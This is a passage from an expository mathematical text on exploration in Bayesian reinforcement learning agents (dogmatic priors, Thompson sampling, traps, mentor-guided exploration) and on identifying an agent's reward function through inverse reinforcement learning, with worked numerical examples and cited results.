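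The agent's choice is correct given its prior. If someone told it the truth before it chose, it would expect to earn $0.4\times1+0.6\times0.5=0.7$, so the information is worth 0.2 to it, but it can learn the truth only by taking the risky action. It refuses because that action is irreversible. If it could return to the safe action after one bad reward, and each reward counted for 0.9 as much as the one before, a single trial would be worth $0.4\times1+0.6\times0.9\times0.5=0.67$, and the agent would try the risky action at once.

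### On-policy value convergence

Such an agent does learn the value of what it is doing. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, $\pi$ the agent's policy and $h$ the record so far. The expectations of a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the normalised discounted reward, differ under two measures by at most the total variation distance between them, so

$$\big|V^\pi_\xi(h)-V^\pi_\mu(h)\big|\;\le\;\sup_A\big|\xi^\pi(A\mid h)-\mu^\pi(A\mid h)\big|.$$

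If the prior contains a grain of truth, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem implies that the right side tends to 0 with $\mu^\pi$-probability 1, and the agent's estimate of the value of its own policy becomes accurate. Leike calls this on-policy value convergence.

He also proves versions that require less than strong merging but depend on the effective horizon, the number of steps after which the remaining rewards carry less than some small share of the total weight. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the rewards more than 459 steps ahead carry less than 1 per cent. If the effective horizon is bounded, weak merging is enough for the value estimate to converge, and almost weak merging is enough for the average error to tend to 0. An agent that uses Laplace's rule can therefore estimate its own value correctly in the long run even though the truth is singular to its prior.

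This may fail if the agent becomes more far-sighted over time. No matter how much data the agent has, Laplace's rule still gives badly wrong forecasts for long enough stretches of tosses, so the agent would misprice a bet on such a stretch.

On-policy convergence gives no guarantee for other policies. For a policy $\tilde\pi$ that the agent does not follow, its estimate is the posterior average

$$V^{\tilde\pi}_\xi(h)=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu(h),$$

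and the record may contain no evidence about how $\tilde\pi$ would do. The agent with prior 0.4 correctly values its own policy at 0.5. It also values the risky action at 0.4 forever, while the true value is either 1 or 0.

### Dogmatic priors

An agent can avoid a harmless action forever if its prior makes the action look dangerous enough. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct such a prior for AIXI, a Bayes-optimal agent that gives positive weight to every computable environment. Their dogmatic prior can make the agent stick to almost any chosen policy.

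1. Choose a computable policy $\pi$, such as "always do nothing", a mixture $\xi$ of all computable environments, and a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent's actions agree with $\pi$. After the first deviation, every reward is 0 forever.
3. Form a new mixture that gives weight $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ to $\nu$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ to $\xi$. Every computable environment still has positive weight.
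4. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give every record the same probability, so their posterior weights never change.
5. Following $\pi$ has the same value under $\nu$ and $\xi$, and so also under the new mixture. Deviating is worth 0 under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so it is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ under the mixture.

The action that $\pi$ prescribes is therefore the only optimal one as long as the agent expects more than $\varepsilon$ from following $\pi$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent keeps doing nothing until it expects to earn less than 1 per cent of the maximum. Because the prior contains a grain of truth, on-policy convergence holds, and the agent learns how little it earns by doing nothing.

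Prediction is much less sensitive to the prior. If a learner with a universal prior predicts a computable deterministic sequence, changing the programming language that defines the prior changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter conclude that no such result can hold for AIXI. A passive learner receives the evidence against a bad prior whatever it predicts, but an agent with a dogmatic prior avoids the actions that would produce this evidence.

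Bayes-optimal agents also stop exploring under priors less contrived than one with a punishment built around a single policy. Laurent Orseau proved that if a class contains all computable environments, no Bayes-optimal policy learns to act optimally in all of them. In some environment, the policy's value stays one half below the best possible from some time on. Orseau called this the "good enough effect", because the agent eventually decides that its current strategy is good enough.

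Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) work through a small case in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives a reward of 0 forever, or 0 until some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a prior probability of one half to the reward staying at 0 forever and $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ to it changing at step $i$. Its discount factor is 0.9.

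At step 0, trying the second action once is worth 0.5875, more than the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent has reason to explore. But if it tries the second action at step 100 and receives 0, its probability for "forever" rises to $102/103$. Another trial is then worth at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times0.45+\tfrac{1}{103}\approx0.455,$$

so the agent gives up. If the second action starts to pay at step 1,000, the agent will never notice, because under its policy this environment and the one that never pays have the same history measure from step 100 on. No trap is involved, since a failed trial costs only one reward.

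A more patient agent explores more. As Leike recounts, Hutter proved that the Bayes-optimal policy becomes optimal in finite Markov environments where the agent can always get from any state to any other, if its effective horizon keeps growing. The reward lost by exploring everything again then becomes negligible next to the rewards still to come. With a bounded horizon, something like a dogmatic prior can keep the agent on a suboptimal policy even in these environments.

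### Thompson sampling and asymptotic optimality

In Thompson sampling, the agent explores by drawing one environment from its posterior, following that environment's optimal policy for one effective horizon, and then drawing again.

With the safe and the risky action, the agent's first draw is the good environment with probability 0.4, in which case it takes the risky action. If it draws the bad environment, it plays safe, its posterior probability for the good environment stays at 0.4, and the next draw has the same probabilities. The probability that it plays safe on all of the first ten draws is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6 per cent. With probability 1, the agent therefore eventually takes the risky action and learns which environment it is in, so the two history measures are mutually singular.

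Leike proves that if the true environment belongs to the agent's countable class and has positive prior weight, Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean. This means that the expected gap

$$V^*_\mu(h_t)-V^{\pi}_\mu(h_t)$$

tends to 0, where $V^*_\mu$ is the highest value that any policy can achieve from the record $h_t$ onwards. The reason is easiest to see in deterministic environments. If a drawn environment promises more than the true one can deliver, the rewards disappoint and the agent learns that the draw was wrong. An environment that promises too little may survive while the agent follows its policy. But the posterior weight of the truth does not tend to 0, so the agent also keeps drawing environments whose optimal policies do well in reality, and the rewards on those occasions are better than the pessimistic environment allows.

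For random environments, Leike uses on-policy convergence instead. Under Thompson sampling, the agent's policy is a random mixture of the candidate environments' optimal policies. The agent's forecasts under this mixture become accurate, so its forecasts must also become accurate under each optimal policy that it keeps following with a probability bounded away from 0.

The agent has to follow each draw for a whole effective horizon, because isolated exploratory steps may reveal nothing. In one of Leike's examples, a large reward lies at the end of a corridor behind a door that unlocks at an unknown time. An agent can find out whether the door is open only by walking the whole corridor, and it has to do so repeatedly. Exploration can also fail because it fades. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent that takes a random action with probability $1/t$ in round $t$ may miss a feature that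 is visible only at exponentially rare times.

### Forced exploration without a model of the environment

An agent can achieve nearly the same guarantee by exploring at a small constant rate, without a model of the environment. Kim and Lee (2026) prove this in *A Model-Free Universal AI* for an agent called AIQI. For each available action, AIQI uses a Bayesian mixture of predictors to forecast its return, which is its discounted reward over the next $H$ steps. With probability $\tau$ it picks an action uniformly at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest forecast. Each return is known only after $H$ steps, so AIQI divides the rounds among several mixtures and updates each mixture once the corresponding return is known.

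The theorem assumes a grain of truth, meaning that the class of predictors contains the actual distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy. This condition is circular, since the policy depends on the predictors, but a known construction can satisfy it. For any $\varepsilon>0$, suitable settings ensure that, with probability 1, the gap between AIQI's value and the best possible value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$. This guarantee holds along the actual history, whereas the result for Thompson sampling concerns only the expected gap. But AIQI never stops exploring, so its gap need not shrink to zero.

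The proof uses the accuracy of AIQI's forecasts for its own policy to show that its forecasts for alternative actions are also accurate. With $|\mathcal A|$ actions, AIQI takes any given sequence of $k$ actions with probability at least $(\tau/|\mathcal A|)^k$. An error in forecasting what would follow such a sequence therefore causes an error at least $(\tau/|\mathcal A|)^k$ times as large in the forecasts for its own policy. Since the errors for its own policy tend to 0, the errors for all action sequences up to any fixed length also tend to 0, and discounting makes longer sequences unimportant.

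The factor can be extremely small. For a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the theorem requires $\tau\le0.001$, and the proof requires a horizon of about 38 steps. With two actions, the lower bound for one particular sequence of 38 actions is about $10^{-125}$. The theorem shows that the agent eventually acts almost optimally, but the proof gives no useful bound on how long this takes.

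Kim and Lee apply the same technique to Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future behaviour as well as the environment. An earlier proof of its optimality relied on an assumption about policies the agent does not follow, and constant random exploration removes the need for it. If another policy generated the history, AIQI learns the values of actions under that policy and can fail to act well where AIXI would succeed.

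### Traps

Asymptotic optimality compares an agent only with what policies can still achieve from its current situation. In the bad environment, Thompson sampling eventually takes the risky action and then receives reward 0 forever. Every other policy would also receive 0 from that point, so the gap is 0 and the agent counts as optimal. AIQI also eventually takes the risky action. With $\tau=0.001$, it does so through exploration with probability 0.0005 per round, so the expected wait is at most 2,000 rounds.

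Regret is a stricter measure because it compares the agent with the best policy from the first round. It is the difference between their expected total rewards over the first $m$ rounds, and it is sublinear if the difference per round tends to 0. Leike proves that asymptotic optimality implies sublinear regret if the environment is recoverable, meaning the agent can always recover from its mistakes, and the discounting meets some minor conditions. Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret under these conditions.

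Without recoverability, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. We can prove this with the two environments from the start of this section. Let $p$ be the probability that an algorithm ever takes the risky action. This probability is the same in both environments, because their records are identical until the algorithm takes the action. In the good environment, the best policy earns 1 per round and an algorithm that never takes the risk earns 0.5, so the regret per round tends to $0.5(1-p)$. In the bad environment, the best policy earns 0.5 and an algorithm that has taken the risk earns 0, so the regret per round tends to $0.5p$. The two limits add up to 0.5, so at least one is 0.25 or more, however much computing power or time the algorithm has and whatever its prior.

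Evidence from safe actions can limit the damage done by traps. Suppose that the safe action also shows a coin toss, with bias 0.6 in the good environment and 0.5 in the bad one. The history measures are then mutually singular even if the agent always takes the safe action. The agent can wait until the likelihood ratio in favour of the good environment reaches 100 and only then take the risky action. The ratio is certain to reach 100 in the good environment. In the bad one it does so with probability at most 1 per cent, by Ville's inequality, so the regret per round is at most 0.005 in the long run. A higher threshold reduces this bound further, though never to 0, since every finite record that is possible in the good environment is also possible in the bad one. Traps therefore do the most damage when the agent cannot get evidence about them without taking the risky action.

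Cohen and colleagues show that requiring an agent to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment is dangerous. They assume that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach the maximum of 1. Under this assumption, if a policy is asymptotically optimal with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, which means that the agent no longer gets recurring, recognisable opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried. They call the second outcome incapacitation.

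The proof starts with an agent that tries some course of action only finitely many times, although it has endless opportunities. Some computable environment is identical to the true one until the agent makes one more attempt, and gives the maximum reward forever after that. Under the agent's policy, the two environments have the same history measure, so the agent would also stop trying in the second one and would not be optimal there. An agent that is optimal in both must therefore try every such course of action infinitely often. If each attempt at something dangerous has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7 per cent.

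The argument works only if the class contains these improbable paradises. An agent that ruled them out would not have to test for them, but its guarantee would cover fewer environments. AIXI includes them in its prior, but the theorem does not apply to it because it gives them little weight and may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable. The good enough effect is therefore an advantage in a dangerous world, although which risks the agent takes depends entirely on its prior.

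### Exploration guided by a mentor

If an agent cannot explore safely, someone who understands the dangers can explore for it. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which sometimes hands control to a mentor, such as a human expert. It keeps one posterior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor, and it measures learning by how far its posteriors would move. When it keeps control, it takes the action that is best under its current beliefs.

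Mentee's prior has finite entropy, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. If the probability of handing over control to the mentor exceeded some positive level infinitely often, Mentee would gain infinite information, so this probability tends to 0. Mentee's forecasts also become accurate for both the mentor's policy and its own. It follows its own policy only because it estimates that policy's value to be at least as high as the mentor's. Both estimates become accurate, so in the long run the true value of Mentee's policy is at least as high as the mentor's. The theorem assumes a bounded effective horizon and priors that give positive weight to the true environment and the mentor's true policy. The mentor does not have to be optimal, and Mentee may come to outperform them.

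Cohen and colleagues tested a simplified version on a ten-by-ten grid with walls, traps and places that dispense rewards. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor. It also outperformed Thompson sampling and two other agents designed to be asymptotically optimal, which all explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7 per cent of the steps. The test favours Mentee because its mentor had perfect knowledge of the only danger.

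The guarantee makes exploration as safe as the mentor, but it does not cover the actions Mentee chooses itself. Suppose the mentor always takes the safe action, and Mentee gives the good environment a prior probability of 0.6. Mentee then values the risky action at 0.6 and the safe one at 0.5, so it takes the risky action as soon as it makes its own choice. If the environment is bad, this action leads Mentee into a trap where it earns 0 forever. The theorem still holds because it compares Mentee with the mentor from the current record onwards, and the mentor would also earn 0 once in the trap.

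An earlier design by Vanessa Kosoy, which Cohen and colleagues describe, prevents this with a stricter rule. The agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. If the mentor always has a positive probability of choosing the best action, the agent's regret is finite. The rule requires a finite number of fully observable states, so that the agent meets the same state again, but general environments may never repeat a state.

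Mentee also learns nothing about the environment from the mentor's refusals to take the risky action. Under its prior, the environment and the mentor's policy are independent, so its probability for the good environment stays at 0.6 however often the mentor declines. To treat the mentor's caution as a warning, Mentee would need assumptions about what the mentor knows and wants.

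## Inferring an agent's values from its behaviour

Anyone who infers values from behaviour needs the kind of assumption that Mentee lacked, one that links what someone does to what they want. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which studies these inferences, call this link a behavioural model. It is a rule that assigns a policy to each reward function.

### Behaviour measures

Let $R$ be a candidate reward function and $\pi_R$ the policy that the behavioural model assigns to it. In an environment $\nu$ that the observer knows, this policy produces the history measure $\nu^{\pi_R}$, which we can call the behaviour measure of $R$. After $n$ rounds, the likelihood ratio of a rival $R'$ to $R$ is

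$$\prod_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_{R'}(a_k\mid h_{k-1})}{\pi_R(a_k\mid h_{k-1})}.$$

The factors for the environment cancel, so only the agent's actions are evidence about its values. If $R$ is true, there are three possibilities:

- The two behaviour measures are equal. The ratio is always 1, and the observer's odds never move from their prior value.
- The measures are mutually singular. The ratio tends to 0, and the observer becomes certain that $R'$ is false.
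- The measures overlap without being equal. With positive probability the ratio settles at a positive number, and the observer stays unsure.

The overlapping case can't occur when an agent faces the same choice indefinitely and makes it independently each time with fixed probabilities. If two candidates give the choice different probabilities, their behaviour measures are singular, like those of two coins with different constant biases. Overlap arises when the evidence runs out, for instance because the agent stops exploring or stops visiting some state, or when the record is finite. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for episodes of fixed length and agents that give every action positive probability, all the candidates' behaviour measures assign probability 0 to the same events, so a single episode can't rule out any candidate.

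### Strength of preference and precision

The most common behavioural model is an exponential chooser, whose odds between two options grow exponentially with the difference in utility:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\beta U(b)}}.$$

The precision $\beta$ determines how reliably the agent picks what it prefers. At $\beta=0$ it chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large it almost always takes the option it prefers most.

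Suppose an agent's utility for tea exceeds its utility for coffee by 0.4, and its precision is 1. It chooses tea with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.4})\approx0.599$. An agent with a utility difference of 0.2 and a precision of 2 chooses tea with the same probability, because the probability depends only on the product of the two numbers. The behaviour measures are equal, so no amount of data can distinguish a mild preference that the agent acts on carefully from a stronger one that it acts on carelessly. If an observer gives the first pair of values a prior probability of 0.25 and the second 0.75, its posterior mean for the utility difference stays at 0.25.

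If the observer knows that the precision is 1, the problem disappears, because differences of 0.4 and 0.2 then give different tea probabilities, 0.599 and 0.550, and the measures are singular. The observer still learns slowly, since the affinity of the two records is 0.29 after 1,000 choices and 0.002 after 5,000.

Adding options lets the observer learn the ratios between the strengths of the agent's preferences, but not the precision. For example, the observer can learn that the agent's preference for tea over coffee is twice as strong as its preference for coffee over water, without learning how strong either preference is.

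### Exploration that fades

An agent that has found its favourite action may reveal little about the rest of its values. Suppose that action A is best under two possible reward functions, but the second-best action is B under one and C under the other. In round $t$ the agent explores by taking its second-best action with probability $p_t$, and otherwise takes A. An observer who sees one exploratory action can identify the true reward function.

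As with the agent that might try the risky action, the result depends on how fast $p_t$ decreases. If $p_t=1/t^2$ from $t=2$ on, the agent has a probability of one half of never exploring, in which case the observer sees nothing informative, so the two behaviour measures overlap. Observing for longer hardly helps, because an agent that has not explored by round 100 has only about a 1 per cent chance of ever doing so.

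If $p_t=1/t$, the agent is certain to explore eventually, so the measures are singular. But this argument assumes that a single exploratory move identifies the reward function. If the agent instead explores by taking its second-best action with probability 0.6 and its third-best with probability 0.4, the loss of affinity in round $t$ is about $0.02/t$. The losses still sum to infinity, so the measures remain singular. But in a million rounds the agent explores only about 13 times on average, and the best test between the two reward functions still errs at least 17 per cent of the time. If the agent explores by picking B or C with equal probability, its exploration gives no information about the reward function, and the measures are equal.

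### What an agent reveals while it learns

In these examples the agent already knows what it likes. Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning to AI research in 1998, asked whether an observer could find an agent's reward function by watching the agent while it learns instead of afterwards. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) answers this question for a bandit, which is a repeated choice among actions with unknown average rewards. The observer sees the actions but not the rewards, and knows the agent's learning algorithm and the average reward of the best action.

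One such algorithm tries all its remaining actions in turn and drops an action once its average reward falls below the highest average by more than $2\sqrt{2\ln T/m}$, where $T$ is the total number of rounds and $m$ is the number of times the agent has tried each remaining action. The number of trials before the agent drops an action therefore shows roughly how much worse that action is than the best one. With a million rounds, an action dropped after about 690 trials was worse than the best by about 0.4, and one dropped after about 2,760 trials was worse by about 0.2. Someone who observed the agent only after it had finished learning could tell that both actions were inferior, but not by how much.

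An observer cannot know an action's reward more accurately than the agent's own trials allow. Guo and colleagues prove that if the agent is expected to try an action $m$ times, every estimator has an expected error of at least $1/(16\sqrt m)$ in some bandit problem. An agent's values are therefore harder to estimate when it learns well, because a good learner tries a bad action only about $\ln T$ times in $T$ rounds. Increasing $T$ from a million to a trillion only doubles that number, which lowers the bound by a factor of $\sqrt2$.

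The agent's exploration must also depend on the rewards it observes. Guo and colleagues give the counterexample of an agent that picks actions at random for a preset number of rounds and then commits to the one with the highest average reward. The agent learns well, but an observer can't infer from its actions how much the average rewards differed.

In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) try to recover an agent's current beliefs about its rewards instead of the rewards themselves. They study agents that take action $a$ with probability $v((\mu_a-\kappa)/\sigma_a)$, where $v$ is a fixed increasing function, $\mu_a$ is the agent's estimate of the reward, $\sigma_a$ is its uncertainty, and $\kappa$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The uncertainty depends on the agent's prior and how often it has tried each action, so the observer can compute it. An observer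 who also knows the probabilities can invert $v$ and find the differences between the estimates exactly.

The inversion becomes unstable when the agent takes one action with probability close to 1. Suppose there are two actions, $\sigma_a=0.5$ for both, and $v$ is the normal distribution function. If the agent takes one action with probability 0.84, an error of 0.0009 in this probability changes the inferred difference by about 0.004. Mistaking a probability of 0.999 for 0.9999, an error of the same size, changes the difference from 3.09 to 3.72. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which the agent is still exploring, and these become rarer as the agent improves.

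An agent's behaviour while it is learning can reveal values that its behaviour after learning would not reveal at all. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example in which one action yields an apple and the other a banana, except that the outcomes are swapped with probability $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon=0.5$, the action has no effect on the outcome, so an agent that knows this behaves identically whichever fruit it likes. An agent that is still learning tends to repeat an action that happened to yield its favourite fruit and to switch after the other fruit. It does so because it wrongly concludes that its choice of action matters, and an observer can infer from this behaviour which fruit it prefers.

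Giles and Chan confirmed this in a small simulated environment, with four reward functions that all lead an experienced agent to the same policy. The posterior probability of the true reward function rose to almost 1 after 500 demonstrations by a fairly precise learning agent, but demonstrations by the experienced agent did not change it. On a five-by-five grid, however, the learning agent revealed more than the experienced agent when the precision was low but less when it was high.

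### Reward functions that no behaviour can separate

When actions have delayed consequences, many reward functions produce the same policy. The best-known source of this ambiguity is potential shaping. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state $s$ and change the reward for going from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In the discounted sum over a whole history, each $\Phi$ term cancels against the next, except for $-\Phi(s_0)$ from the initial state. The agent can't influence that term, so its preferences among policies do not change.

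Consider an agent that is either at home or at the office and decides each day whether to stay or move. Its discount factor is 0.9. One candidate reward function is 0 everywhere. The other gives −0.9 for entering the office, 0.1 for each further day there, 1 for leaving, and 0 for staying at home. This second function is the first one shaped with $\Phi(\text{office})=-1$ and $\Phi(\text{home})=0$. A reward of 1 for leaving tomorrow is worth 0.9 today, which cancels the −0.9 for entering, and the daily 0.1 makes up for any delay in leaving. An exponential chooser with either reward function moves with probability one half every day, so the behaviour measures are equal.

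*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues all such ambiguities for several behavioural models. For an exponential chooser that plans ahead and whose precision the observer knows, the only two are potential shaping and redistribution, which changes the rewards of different outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. Samples of behaviour also give the observer no information about the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach.

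The ambiguity is larger for an agent that always acts optimally. Its policy shows which actions are best in the states it reaches, and any reward function that makes those actions best fits the policy. An exponential chooser's mistakes are informative because it makes worse mistakes less often.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the whole set of solutions in one formula. They consider an agent that maximises its discounted reward plus $\lambda$ times the randomness (entropy) of its choices, which makes it an exponential chooser with precision $1/\lambda$. For any policy $\pi$ that gives every action positive probability, and any function $v$ on states, exactly one reward function produces $\pi$ and gives the states the values $v$:

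$$f(s,a)=\lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

The function $v$ can be chosen freely because the policy reflects only an action's total appeal, not how much of it comes from the immediate reward and how much from the state the action leads to. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, so $n$ remain undetermined. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to econometric work from 2002 and stresses that it holds however rich the data are.

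Some methods choose one reward function from the set. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) imposes a normalisation, while *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for reward functions with a simple structure, such as few non-zero entries. A Bayesian can include a preference for simplicity in the prior. If the true reward function is complicated, data from the same situation will never correct the choice, because the candidates all have the same behaviour measure.

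Often this doesn't matter. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. An observer with the right behavioural model and unlimited data from an exponential chooser can therefore learn the agent's ranking of policies, even without knowing the agent's precision. That ranking is enough to help the agent in the environment where the observer watched it, but not to predict what the agent would do if the environment changed, or to weigh the agent's wants against someone else's, which requires knowing their absolute strength.

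### Several environments and discount factors

Watching the same agent in a second situation can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the agent in the home and office example now has a discount factor of 0.5. Tomorrow's refund of 1 is worth only 0.5 today, so entering the office has a net cost of 0.4. With precision 1, an agent that faces the toll now chooses to be at home the next day with probability 0.599, wherever it is today. An agent with a reward of 0 everywhere still does so with probability 0.5. The two agents' behaviour measures, which were equal at a discount factor of 0.9, are now mutually singular.

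Cao and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind. Suppose that two reward functions both fit the agent's policies in two environments. By their formula, the difference between the reward functions must equal $w(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(s')\mid s,a]$ for some function $w$, with the discount factor and transition probabilities of the first environment. It must also equal the same expression for some function $\tilde w$, with those of the second. If the two expressions can be equal for all states and actions only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant, the reward functions differ only by a constant, which never affects behaviour. In the example with home and office, this condition holds whenever the two discount factors differ.

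The two situations also need to differ enough. With a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.5, the agent that faces the toll would choose home with probability 0.5025. The affinity between its behaviour and the indifferent agent's would then take about 740,000 choices to fall to 0.1, compared with about 470 at a discount factor of 0.5. Cao and colleagues make the same point about the linear equations that determine the reward function, which may have a unique solution that is very sensitive to errors in the estimated policies.

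A deadline can serve the same purpose as a second environment. On the last day, an agent at home cannot expect a refund, so if it faces the toll it stays at home with probability 0.711. Cao and colleagues give conditions under which changes in behaviour near a deadline identify the reward function up to a constant, provided that the reward does not vary over time and the observer knows any final payment. Knowing that the reward depends only on the state can also be enough. In the home and office example, this rules out the toll, which depends on the agent's decision to move.

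Redistributing reward among an action's outcomes can leave behaviour unchanged in one environment but change it greatly in another. Suppose that an action leads to a win or a loss with equal probability. If the rewards for a win and a loss are 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 10 and $-9$, the expected reward is 0.5 in each case, so all three reward functions produce the same behaviour. If the probability of a win rises to 0.9, the expected rewards become 0.9, 0.1 and 8.1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the transition probabilities change for every state and action, reward functions that differ only by redistribution in the old environment can make any policy look optimal in the new one. This result requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as the action.

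An observer may not need an agent's exact reward function to predict its behaviour in new situations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof that sufficiently varied environments, with linearly independent transition matrices, allow an inferred reward function to transfer to other environments even if it is not fully identified. In games, an agent's environment includes the other players. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that one fixed pair of policies may not determine a player's exact reward function, and instead looks for one that gives nearly the same best responses.

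### When the behavioural model is wrong

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its values into actions. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee by 0.4 but has a habit of accepting the default, which acts like an extra utility of 1 for that option. If coffee is the default, the agent picks tea with probability $1/(1+e^{0.6})\approx0.354$. As data accumulate, an observer who leaves habits out of the model becomes certain that the agent prefers coffee by 0.6, and their forecasts of its choices become exactly right. Accurate prediction therefore doesn't show that the inferred values are correct.

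Suppose now that someone tosses a coin before each choice to set the default. The agent picks tea with probability 0.354 when coffee is the default and 0.802 when tea is. An observer who still ignores the default can fit only the average, 0.578, and infers a preference for tea of about 0.32. This is close to the true preference, but the observer's forecasts are now wrong under both defaults. The true distribution is also singular to the observer's prior, since no candidate allows the choice to depend on the default. A test for such a dependence would expose the faulty model, which no test could have done while coffee was always the default.

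The observer might try to learn the behavioural model along with the values, but then the problem of precision returns in a worse form. An agent that prefers coffee by 0.4 and has a precision of $-1$, so that it tends to choose what it likes less, also picks tea with probability 0.599. Reversing the signs of all an agent's utilities and of its precision leaves its behaviour the same in every choice, whatever the options, so varying the situation doesn't help. Hardly anyone would take the perverse account seriously, but the observer can exclude it only through the prior. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations does not solve this problem, because some degenerate combinations of values and behavioural model are as simple as the reasonable one.

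Experiments show that the errors can be large. Giles and Chan gave each of 25 reward functions on their grid a prior probability of 4 per cent. When the observer wrongly assumed that a learning agent was already experienced, the posterior probability of the true reward function was barely above 4 per cent after 181 demonstrations. The opposite mistake was about as harmful. The earliest demonstrations misled the observer most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers record them. An observer who knew that the agent was learning usually did well, even with the details of its learning rule wrong.

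Whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct values depends on what "nearly correct" means for values. Skalse and Abate point out that numerical closeness is a poor standard. A preference of 0.05 for tea is close to a preference of 0.05 for coffee, but they lead to opposite choices. Preferences of 0.4 and 4 for tea are further apart but lead to the same choice. Skalse and Abate construct distances that are 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. A small distance guarantees that someone who optimises the wrong function loses little, as measured by the right one.

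### An agent that wants the observer to learn

The discussion so far assumes that the agent acts as if nobody were watching. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a robot both try to maximise the human's reward, but only the human sees it, so the human has a reason to act in ways that help the robot learn it. Leike proved a convergence result for this setting in very general environments. The robot has a prior over reward functions that includes the true one, and it maximises expected reward under its beliefs.

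The result has two main assumptions. The first is that the human is asymptotically optimal in mean, as Thompson sampling is. The second is teachability, which means that if, for any policy, the value according to the robot's beliefs differs from the true value by more than $\varepsilon$ infinitely often, then the human also falls short of the best achievable value by more than $\varepsilon$ infinitely often. So whenever the robot is badly mistaken about the human's values, the human has some way to teach it and gets less value by not doing so.

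Under these assumptions there is a policy for the robot, namely Thompson sampling, with which the pair converges in probability to an approximate Nash equilibrium, where neither could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing policy alone. The proof has three steps:

1. The human's policy and the robot's Thompson sampling both belong to a class of policies that both players' priors cover, so each player has a grain of truth about the other.
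2. Both players are asymptotically optimal, so each comes to play an almost best response. The robot's response, however, is only best according to its own beliefs about the reward.
3. Since the human's shortfall vanishes, teachability implies that the robot's mistakes about the reward vanish too, so its response is almost best by the true reward as well.

Leike calls the teachability assumption somewhat of a cheat because it combines several steps. The human must have time to provide the information, the robot must change its behaviour in response, and both must then adopt better policies. He also thinks the assumption is too strong, since it must hold even for policies the robot never follows. The third step also seems to need more than the assumptions provide, because optimality in mean allows the human to fall short infinitely often, as long as this becomes rare. Such lapses are enough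 to satisfy the teachability condition even if the robot's mistakes never shrink.

He also doubts the assumption that the human learns to act optimally. The success of value learning should not depend on it, although he considers it less far-fetched for a human who has a superintelligent assistant. Even if the human and the robot reach a Nash equilibrium, the outcome may be poor. Suppose that each presses one of two buttons, and the human's reward is 1 if both press the left one, 0.5 if both press the right one, and 0 otherwise. Both pressing the right button is an equilibrium, even if the robot knows the human's values perfectly, because neither gains by switching alone.

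## Learning the values of agents that are learning too

A human who wants a robot to learn their values has a reason to be predictable. Opponents in a game may have no such reason, and each may also change its behaviour as it learns about the other. Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, describes the resulting feedback loop between two agents, A and B. A acts on what it has learned about B, and B sees this and may respond by behaving differently, so A's attempt to learn B's behaviour can change that behaviour.

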